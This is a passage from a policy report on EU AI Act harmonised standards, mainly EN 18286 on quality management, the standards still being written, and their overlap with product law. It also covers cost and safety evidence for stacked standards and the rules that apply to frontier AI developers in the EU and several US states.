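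The standard's final wording may differ, but the October 2025 draft requires a company to start by identifying the legal requirements for its AI systems and writing a strategy for meeting them. For each essential requirement, the company chooses one or more of the four routes described above. It then needs procedures for the whole life of the system, including design, testing, data management, suppliers, changes and monitoring after the sale. Senior managers must assign responsibilities and review whether the procedures work.

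The maker of the tumour detector might have to record how it will show that the software is accurate enough, who approves a retrained model and what happens when a hospital reports a missed tumour. The draft suggests adding these requirements to the processes device makers already have under ISO 13485.

The drafters also addressed several terms that confuse engineers. They define quality as meeting regulatory requirements, and a note explains that this differs from ISO 9001, where quality includes customers' expectations. Another note distinguishes validation as a procedure from what machine-learning engineers call validation data. Risk has the same meaning as in ISO/IEC Guide 51, but harm now includes interference with fundamental rights. To judge the severity of such interference, a company considers how many people it affects, whether it can be reversed and whether children are at risk.

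This definition of risk is one reason the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose. It found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in both the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Manage AI according to the organisation's policy and objectives | Comply with the AI Act |
| Intended users | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Providers of AI systems, mainly high-risk ones |
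| Meaning of risk | Effect of uncertainty, which can include a financial loss | Probability and severity of harm, including harm to fundamental rights |
| How the company sets the scope | Chooses which of its activities to include | Lists the AI systems covered, taking account of legal requirements and intended purpose |
| Effect under the AI Act | No presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers |

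A company that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse much of its work, such as its procedures for audits and records. One annex of the draft maps its clauses to ISO/IEC 42001 and another maps them to ISO 9001, but matching clauses can still require different work. For example, a company whose risk assessment focused on lost revenue would have to redo it to focus on risks to patients.

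EN 18286 covers Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, and leaves the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15 to other standards. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it does not limit how many tumours the software may miss. Until the Commission cites the other standards, the company has to fill the gaps in its compliance strategy with its own methods. It may then have to revise the strategy each time a new standard appears.

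The drafters also took their definitions of harm, risk, fundamental rights and verification from EN 18228, the future standard on risk management, which was still a working draft in October 2025. If JTC 21 changes those definitions before it publishes EN 18228, two harmonised standards for the same law could define risk differently. The committee could then correct EN 18286 in its next edition, but companies would already have written their procedures around the first.

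It is unclear whether CEN and CENELEC's members skipped the final vote on EN 18286. A record on the standards website iTeh shows the formal approval stage closing on 11 June 2026, the same day it began. That entry could mark the end of an ordinary vote or a formality after the members skipped one. EN 18286 was probably not among the six drafts that the small group had to finish, because CEN and CENELEC were already preparing its public enquiry when they announced the shortcut.

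### What is still missing

The Commission requested standards on ten topics, and EN 18286 covers one of them. As of October 2026, the other nine were still in development. Each would help answer questions that the maker of the tumour detector faces now:

| Topic | Article of the Act | Question for the tumour detector |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Which risks to patients' health and rights must the company assess? |
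| Data quality and governance | 10 | How many kinds of scanner and patient should the images cover? |
| Logging | 12 | What should the software record about each mammogram? |
| Transparency | 13 | What information about errors must hospitals receive? |
| Human oversight | 14 | How should a radiologist be able to overrule the software? |
| Accuracy | 15 | How should the company measure missed tumours? |
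| Robustness | 15 | Which changes in image quality must the software withstand? |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | How should the company protect the model from tampering? |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | What should the notified body check? |

JTC 21 is also drafting a Technical Report, prCEN/CLC/TR 18347, to explain how the standards fit together. Companies need it because the Commission's 2025 review found problems on this point. Without it, a company may not know whether a missed tumour on a blurred image counts as a problem of accuracy, robustness, data quality or all three.

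EN 18286 entered public enquiry in the autumn of 2025, and the Commission cited it almost a year later. If a draft entered its enquiry in January 2027 and took about as long, it would reach the Official Journal around the end of that year. By then the rules for recruitment software and other Annex III uses would already apply, but product manufacturers would still have about seven months before the rules applied to them.

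The work also has an earlier deadline, 28 February 2027, when the Commission's request expires. A harmonised standard has to respond to a request, so if most of the work is unfinished by then, the Commission will presumably have to extend the request or issue another.

### The two lists of product laws

Overlap with product law depends on where a product appears in Annex I of the Act:

| List | Products | How the Act's high-risk requirements apply |
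|---|---|---|
| Section A | Toys, recreational boats, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and laboratory tests | Directly, alongside the product law |
| Section B | Cars and other road vehicles, tractors, marine equipment, railways, civil aviation and, since July 2026, machinery | Through the sector's own rules |

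The maker of an AI lift has to meet the Act's requirements directly, usually as part of the assessment it already needs under lift law. For the pedestrian-braking function, a carmaker instead follows vehicle rules, and the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes those rules.

Regulation 2026/1744 moved machinery out of Section A. Lawmakers argued that the AI Act and the new Machinery Regulation might overlap and that the sector had special needs. To avoid a gap in protection, they required the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and serious incidents. Medical devices stayed in Section A, at least for now.

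Machine builders still depend on the late standards after the move to Section B. Until CEN and CENELEC produce AI standards for machinery, a company can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to get a presumption of conformity under machinery law. A manufacturer whose neural network stops a press when a hand gets too close may therefore be waiting for the same JTC 21 documents as the maker of the tumour detector.

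For products still in Section A, the amendment adds several ways to reduce duplication. The Commission has to look in all these sectors, not only in medical devices, for duties that a product law already covers. It must also ask CEN and CENELEC for documents that help companies comply with the Act and a product law together. A lift manufacturer might then get one procedure for testing both the door mechanism and the AI that detects people in the doorway. But these documents are supposed to build on harmonised standards that the Commission has already cited, so most will have to wait for JTC 21.

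Cybersecurity has a simpler solution. If a high-risk system meets the relevant conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, authorities must treat it as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Lawmakers repeated this rule from the Cyber Resilience Act in the AI Act to make it easier to find. However, meeting the AI Act's requirements does not satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act.

The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", which companies such as BMW had found too broad. Software that only adds convenience or improves efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety. In a lift, an AI model that sends cars to busy floors would normally fall outside the definition, while one that keeps the doors open for a person would fall within it. The condition about failure may be hard to apply, since a company has to work out what could happen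 when software that seems harmless fails. If the model that assigns lifts could also send a car to a floor during a fire, the manufacturer would have to treat it as a safety component.

### Who gets to write the standards?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the Commission oversees this work. It argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the public cannot see who the experts work for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and ensure a better balance of interests.

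The legal argument rests on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law. In 2024 it recognised an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the process of writing them must also be open.

The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. Drafts and minutes have no legal effect, so in its view the 2024 judgment does not cover them. It added that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also pointed out that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. The Commission's officials attend meetings as observers but do not write the text.

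This answer is weaker on policy than on law. By the time a standard has legal effect, the committee has settled most of the important choices. The public can comment at the enquiry stage, but without minutes it is hard to know which alternatives the experts rejected and why. Under the October 2025 shortcut, the committee may leave those comments for the next edition.

The two sides also disagree about who takes part. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But outsiders cannot use the platform that holds the results, and the Commission admits that it has no official statistics. The category of independents is also hard to interpret if consultants do not have to name their clients. Even accurate numbers would not show who writes most of the text or who can afford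 to attend every meeting.

Companies do have a good reason to be there. They know how the technology works and will have to apply the standards. The Commission rejected using its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups because those rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That objection does not apply to disclosure, since engineers could declare their employers and still take part.

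Other groups have some influence too. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups. It contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and welcomed the standard in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, but this has to cover every subject, not just AI.

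The European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission on 25 November 2026, according to the office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had nevertheless asked the Commission to be more open.

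These standards raise concerns beyond those of ordinary technical work because the people writing them also have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights, as the European Ombudsman stressed when opening the inquiry, in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*. For the tumour detector, experts in medical imaging can explain how to measure missed tumours in different groups of patients, but deciding how large a difference between the groups is acceptable is partly a political choice.

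### Was the faster procedure a mistake?

The boards of CEN and CENELEC defend their shortcut as a balance between speed and consensus. The small group contains people who already worked on the drafts, the wider working groups can still comment, and the public enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders. Companies needed texts they could use as the law's deadlines approached.

Skipping the last vote matters less under the shortcut than it would after an ordinary enquiry, when the committee revises the draft and members need another chance to check it. Under the shortcut, the committee postpones its response to the comments, so a second vote would mostly concern text that members have already approved.

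Postponing comments does more harm. Suppose a national body supports a draft on accuracy but points out that its test method would hide poor results for patients with dense breast tissue. The committee could publish the draft anyway and correct the mistake only in the next edition. If the Commission cited the first edition, companies could meanwhile use the flawed test to claim a presumption of conformity. The Commission can prevent this by refusing to cite the standard or citing only part of it, so its review becomes more important.

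For that review, the Commission uses its own staff, with support from its research centre, and a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Reviewers check whether the requirements are clear, the tests are reproducible and the text fits the law. Under one criterion, requirements should cover the design and properties of products, not a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 fits that criterion badly because its draft has clauses on competence and resources, but Article 17 itself regulates the company's quality system. Standards on accuracy and robustness will be a better test of whether reviewers insist on measurable results.

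### Did the delay fix anything?

In principle, the Act could have applied without any standards. The EN 18286 draft notes that lawmakers write essential requirements so that assessors can use them even where no harmonised standard exists. On this view, postponing the rules was a choice to make compliance cheaper, and it meant that people affected by high-risk AI had to wait longer for protection.

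Lawmakers replied that the lack of standards, guidance and national authorities would have raised costs too much. Small companies would have suffered most, because a company without a presumption of conformity has to design its own tests and defend them to an authority that may have no experience of AI. Different countries could also have accepted different evidence for the same product. By July 2026, with most standards unfinished and the first rules days away, postponement was probably the better option.

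However, Regulation 2026/1744 sets fixed new dates that do not depend on when the standards are ready. It directs the Commission to have support ready in time but does not provide for another postponement if that support is late. So far, one standard has been cited during the extra time, and it was nearly complete when the postponement took effect. The delay will have been worthwhile only if JTC 21 finishes most of the others early enough for companies to use them.

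If that fails, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. The Commission told the Ombudsman it had no plans to do so and preferred to fill gaps with guidance, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance is quicker to produce but gives no presumption of conformity.

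Common specifications could make it clearer who is responsible for the rules, because the Commission is a public body that answers to the European Parliament. But the Commission would need the engineering knowledge that companies bring to JTC 21, and it might take just as long as JTC 21 to write nine complicated documents. The Commission could more practically write a short specification for one urgent gap, such as how to report accuracy for different groups of people, and replace it when the standard is ready.

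In October 2026 the Commission proposed a wider reform of European standard-setting. The proposal covers common specifications and would let interim outputs from standards work support conformity. This could help a company that must choose its test methods before JTC 21 publishes the final standard. But the company would have to repeat work, as it does with other provisional documents, and an authority would need to know which version the company had used and how long that version remained acceptable.

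The reform would also affect the argument about transparency. The Commission has defended keeping drafts confidential by saying that they have no legal effect. If interim documents can help a company show that it complies with the law, that secrecy becomes harder to defend, and the public would have a stronger claim to see the documents and to know who wrote them.

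## Do stacked standards make products safer, and what do they cost?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI products made under one safety standard with similar products made under several. The closest evidence on safety comes from an older workplace standard and from medical device recalls. Cost estimates are more detailed, but most are forecasts.

### Evidence from workplace safety

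OHSAS 18001, the basis for ISO 45001, was a management-system standard for health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required procedures but set no limit on failures, in this case accidents. Certified workplaces may have fewer injuries because the standard works, or because workplaces that are already safe are more likely to seek a certificate, which researchers call selection.

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) estimated that certification to a safety management system standard reduced injury and illness cases by 20% at workplaces in the United States. They combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with government data on injuries, matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones, and compared how injuries changed in each group. For example, if injuries fell from ten to seven a year at certified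 sites and from ten to nine at the others, the estimated effect of certification would be two fewer injuries a year.

The study covered roughly 300 certified sites, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification*. BSI sells certification, and an association of certifiers supplied the data, according to Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace*. A bigger concern is that matching can't remove differences nobody recorded. For example, a new manager who cares about safety might apply for a certificate and replace dangerous machines in the same year.

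A larger Danish study, *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024), compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 others and found no improvement after certification. The certified workplaces already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents two years before certification, and the difference was practically the same, at 15%, three years afterwards. Safer workplaces may have chosen to certify, or workplaces may have improved while preparing for the audit. In the second case the standard did help, but too early for the study to count the benefit.

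Denmark also exempted certified workplaces from a labour inspectorate visit (Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues, 2022, *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*). The certificate therefore partly replaced another check instead of adding to it, which could explain some of the difference from the American result. In Spain, Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues (2019) found that certified companies had no better accident rates than uncertified ones.

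Madsen and colleagues also surveyed 630 certified Danish workplaces and 1,917 others about what they did to prevent harm. On average, the certified workplaces reported more procedures, such as risk assessments, and more practical measures. But one small group of them had many procedures and few practical measures, and another did considerably less than uncertified workplaces. The survey may understate how many certified workplaces do little in practice, because the workplaces reported on themselves and the researchers counted an answer as a yes when employer and employee representatives disagreed on a yes-or-no question.

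All these studies are about worker safety, not product safety. A carmaker could protect its factory staff well and still sell a car that fails to detect pedestrians.

### Evidence from recalls of AI devices

Two studies examined whether manufacturers recall FDA-authorised AI devices more often when the devices lack clinical evidence: *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

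| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Comparison | No reported clinical validation against some | Missing information about clinical studies against a reported study |
| Result after adjustment | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high | Rate of recall 1.39 times as high |
| 95% interval | 1.6 to 4.7 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

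Lee and colleagues also found that 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. This suggests that some problems could have been found before the devices were sold.

The evidence from Ren and colleagues is weaker than their conclusion implies. Manufacturers recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical study and 7.8% of those without one. Adjusting for other characteristics, such as whether the device included hardware, removed much of this difference. The interval for missing information includes 1, the value for no difference. The two studies also used the FDA's list of AI devices, so they examined many of the same products and do not independently confirm each other.

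Neither study recorded whether manufacturers followed ISO 14971, IEC 62304 or any other safety standard. The only standard in Ren and colleagues' data is DICOM, a format for storing and sending medical images. Manufacturers recalled 3.6% of the devices that followed DICOM and 6.7% of those with no information about DICOM. This difference isn't evidence that DICOM prevents recalls, because the second group probably includes many devices that don't process images.

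Recalls are also a poor measure of safety. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* covers a group of high-risk devices, most of them implants, that the FDA had approved based on major clinical studies. By July 2025, companies had recalled 35% of them, but this doesn't show that clinical studies make implants more dangerous. A standard that makes a company investigate complaints properly could increase its recalls while making patients safer.

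There are too few AI devices for a study to detect a modest effect. A study would need about 6,700 devices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the recall rate from 5% to 4%.

Direct counts of harm would be better, but few exist. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, point out that reports of adverse events don't show how many patients were exposed to the software, and they describe the evidence that governance processes reduce harm to patients as limited. Counting a model's mistakes doesn't reliably show how much harm patients suffer. In Kenyan clinics, reviewers found actively harmful AI recommendations in 7.8% of 1,469 consultations, yet a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure.

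### What the EU rules might cost

The most detailed cost estimates for the AI Act come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the European Commission paid for while drafting the law. The estimates are based on a typical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop.

| What the company pays for | Estimate |
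|---|---|
| Meeting the technical requirements for one system | €29,277 |
| Having an outside body assess the AI separately | €23,000 |
| Having it assessed together with the rest of the product | €16,800 |
| Setting up a new quality system and assessing one product | €193,000–330,050 |
| Upgrading an existing quality system and assessing one product | €117,750–174,800 |
| Maintaining the quality system | €71,400 a year |

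A company would not pay every amount in the table, because some are alternatives. The €29,277 figure is for a company that had done none of the required work before. Renda and colleagues expected existing good practice to bring the average down to €18,629 by 2025.

The quality-system figures rest mainly on two interviews with one expert from Philips. Six of the 11 respondents to a workshop survey found them the most realistic estimates. Most experts at the workshop thought the assumed wage of €32 an hour was too low. The totals also leave out legal fees and sales lost while waiting for approval.

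These numbers caused a public dispute in 2021. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, claimed that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025 and a small business up to €400,000. CEPS, the research institute that led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). CEPS was right about the €30 billion, because the think tank had applied the costs to all AI, while the study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. Its objection to the €400,000 was weaker, because the study itself gives €401,450 as the upper estimate for the first year, for a company with 100 employees and no quality system.

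It is unclear how many AI companies already have a quality system. Commission staff believed most did and so left it out of their impact assessment, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021).

### How much of that is duplication?

It is easy to confuse the cost of a rule with the cost of its overlap with other rules. Suppose a lift already needs an outside assessment, and a new law requires one for its AI too. On the study's figures, the AI assessment costs €23,000 if the company arranges it separately and €16,800 if one body does both assessments together. Duplication costs €6,200, and the other €16,800 pays for work that the older assessment doesn't include. Merging the two procedures would save 27% of the €23,000. Abolishing the AI assessment would save the full amount but remove the check.

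Even the €6,200 figure rests on Renda and colleagues' assumption that a joint assessment would halve the time spent on documentation and testing. They did not observe companies doing both joint and separate assessments.

By their figures, upgrading an existing quality system costs between €75,250 and €155,250 less than building one from scratch. A company that built a separate system for AI alongside its old one could waste roughly that much, and would then pay for two sets of annual audits.

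Official forecasts of savings often combine both kinds of cost. Skiotytė's *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for the European Parliament, separates administrative simplification from changes to the safeguards themselves. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) forecasts savings of up to €5 billion by 2029. That figure covers data, privacy and cybersecurity rules as well as AI, so it doesn't measure the cost of overlapping AI standards.

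### Small companies pay more per employee

Renda and colleagues assumed that about half the cost of setting up a quality system is the same for a company of any size. Their formula gives these first-year costs for a company that has no quality system and sells one AI product:

| Employees | Total | Per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
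| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |

The total for ten employees is probably too high, because it includes a full-time person to look after the quality system. Still, a small company can't avoid the minimum charges. The assessor BSI charges an application fee in advance and keeps it even if the application fails, according to its 2025 price list, *Fees for Conformity Assessment*.

Industry figures are higher. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article criticising the Act, cites a German AI Association estimate of €300,000 a year, mostly for certification. The association represents companies that would benefit from lighter rules, but the Commission's figure is also a forecast, and neither comes from companies' accounts.

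Developers can pass some of the cost on to hospitals, carmakers and eventually customers. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* warns that simply adding up compliance costs misses this, along with any disproportionate effect on small companies. Some businesses told Renda and colleagues that they might avoid regulated AI altogether. If one of them abandons a better tumour detector, it has no compliance costs for that product, but patients lose the benefit of better detection.

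### Useful redundancy or more paperwork?

Supporters of overlapping standards argue that each one catches problems the others miss. In Qualcomm's hands-off driving example, ISO 21448 led to nine safety requirements for a hazard that ISO 26262 left to ordinary quality management.

Critics reply that extra standards divide responsibility and reward companies for producing documents. For example, the safety team may assume that the AI team has checked the training images, while the AI team assumes that the supplier did. Each team can then have complete documentation even if nobody checked the images.

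The disagreement depends on how many more defects a second standard helps a team catch and how much time it takes from the first analysis. In an invented example, a product has 100 dangerous defects, and a team following one standard misses 20. If a second standard requires new evidence and the team uses it to catch 15 of those, five remain. If the team reuses the same test images and assumptions, it might catch just two, leaving 18. And if documentation for the second standard takes so much time that the team misses 30 defects in its first analysis, it has to catch more than ten of those under the second standard to make the product safer than it would be with one.

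The data on AI devices offer a rough parallel. Ren and colleagues searched American adverse event reports and European manufacturers' safety notices. Of the 77 devices they found, 61 appeared in only one source, so a regulator relying on either alone would have missed many. However, 16 appeared in both, when only two or three would have if the sources had been independent. More than half of the recalled devices appeared in neither.

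People don't provide an independent check either. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe an experiment in which a biased AI system reduced the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the AI's output did not significantly protect their accuracy.

The content of a second standard probably matters more than the number of standards. A systematic review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, found that combining several kinds of safety measure had moderate to strong effects, particularly when they included engineering controls (physical changes to equipment or the workplace). By analogy, a second standard that requires a carmaker to add a radar check is more likely to help than one that requires it to describe the camera again.

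The two arguments make different predictions:

| Observation | If overlap is useful redundancy | If overlap is mostly paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| What the second analysis finds | Serious defects that the first one missed | Mainly gaps in the documents |
| Changes to the product | New tests, sensors or limits on use | Few or none |
| A problem that involves two teams | At least one team deals with it | Each team leaves it to the other |
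| Dangerous defects in the finished product | Fewer | The same number or more |

A good test would compare the second standard with another use of the same time. Researchers could plant defects in a pedestrian-braking system and randomly assign engineering teams to three groups. The first would follow one standard, the second would follow the same standard and spend extra hours on testing, and the third would follow it and spend those extra hours on a second standard. If the third group did no better than the second, any benefit over the first group would come from the extra work rather than the overlap. Researchers should count the dangerous defects that remain, because counting completed documents would favour the group with two standards.

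An experiment like this would not show what happens over years of use. The postponement of the EU's high-risk rules could help researchers study that, since some devices first sold before August 2028 will stay exempt while similar newer ones must comply. Manufacturers can choose whether to release a device before or after that date, so a simple comparison would have the same selection problem as the workplace studies. Researchers would need each device's error rates from before the deadline, and hospitals would have to record how often they use the software and how often it contributes to harm.

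## Which overlapping rules apply to frontier AI developers?

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, has no counterpart to ISO 26262 or ISO 14971. These models have no single intended use, so a developer can't start from one hazard, such as a missed pedestrian. Developers instead face laws, a code of practice, promises to governments and rules they wrote themselves. Several have important dates still ahead.

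| Rules | Legal force in early December 2026 | What is provisional about them |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | Binding, and enforceable since August 2026 | Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Harmonised standards can take its place |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | The state must review key definitions by 1 January 2027, then every year |
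| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027 | The regulator can add detailed rules |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027 | Framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards |
| Companies' own safety frameworks | Enforceable in California against large developers | A company can rewrite its framework if it publishes its reasons |

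### The EU code of practice

The AI Act has extra requirements for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

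The Act leaves the methods open, and the code fills them in. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has ten commitments. The central one is to write and follow a safety and security framework, which works like this:

1. The company defines tiers of risk and decides what level is acceptable.
2. It describes the safeguards it would need at each tier.
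3. It estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far.
4. Before releasing a model, it evaluates the risks and compares them with its criteria.
5. If the risks are unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, gets an unredacted copy. The company sets its own criteria, as it would under ISO 14971. The code sets no numerical limit on how much help a model may give someone trying to make a biological weapon.

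Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. But it isn't bound by the code's fixed deadlines for reporting incidents, because the Act requires only that they be reported "without undue delay".

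Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice doesn't give a developer a presumption of conformity, which the EU AI Act reserves for harmonised standards such as EN 18286. The code's objectives state that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory broke the law. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* overstates the code's legal effect by saying that regulators will assume companies following it meet the Act's requirements.

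Under the Act, companies can rely on the code until a harmonised standard is available. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for these models. EN 18286 took almost three and a half years from the Commission's first request to its citation, so the code could remain in use for a long time.

The code's requirements for signatories can change even if its text stays the same. Their frameworks must be "state of the art", which the code defines as going beyond best practice. If researchers publish a better test for dangerous capabilities next month, a signatory may have to adopt it. An undated reference to an ISO standard has a similar effect, but in that case a committee votes on the new text.

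The code's drafters handled terminology more carefully than most. The AI Act's definitions take precedence over any competing reading of the code, a rule like the one in ISO/PAS 8800. The drafters also wrote "risk modelling" where many AI researchers would write "threat modelling", because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

### Three state laws from one template

California's law came first. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Later training counts towards the total. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law covers the model, although neither stage alone would have reached the limit.

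Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models.

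Companies were writing such frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company still decides what to promise. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A strict framework therefore carries more legal risk than a vague one, which gives companies an incentive to write vague ones.

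Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects instead that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, and has to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The organisation campaigns for stronger AI rules, but the text of SB 53 supports this objection. The law requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but does not require an audit.

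New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the original text before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the new version uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. Unlike California's law, it exempts academic institutions.

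California's and New York's requirements still differ slightly in wording. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of ten subjects, from cybersecurity to internal governance, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A short framework that meets California's requirement might therefore not meet New York's.

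Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws share a core template and that the most notable addition is an independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must register from 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it.

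All three laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their main penalty clauses apply only to large ones. A start-up with a very large model and $300 million in revenue would have to report an incident but would face no fine under those clauses for failing to do so.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has preferred promises from AI companies over regulation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

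*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. Its text leaves open the possibility that the measures will become law later.

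In early December the companies agreed dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| By the end of | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up the internal team, engage an outside auditor and publish a dated plan for its technical safeguards |
| January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those safeguards, and try to convene the board committee to check compliance |

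These are deadlines for setting up the system. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The minimum standards are also internal, so six companies could adopt six different ones, although they have agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards.

The choice of auditor is another weak point. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work. A company could try to use one auditor for both the accord and Illinois, but it would have to define the job broadly, because the accord's auditor checks whether controls work and the Illinois auditor checks whether the company complied with the law.

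### Technical documents in preparation

Testing models for dangerous capabilities still needs a specification, and three bodies are working on parts of it. One of them, SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, is preparing ISO/IEC TS 25568, which gives guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems. That subject is broader than frontier AI because it includes small models such as simple image generators.

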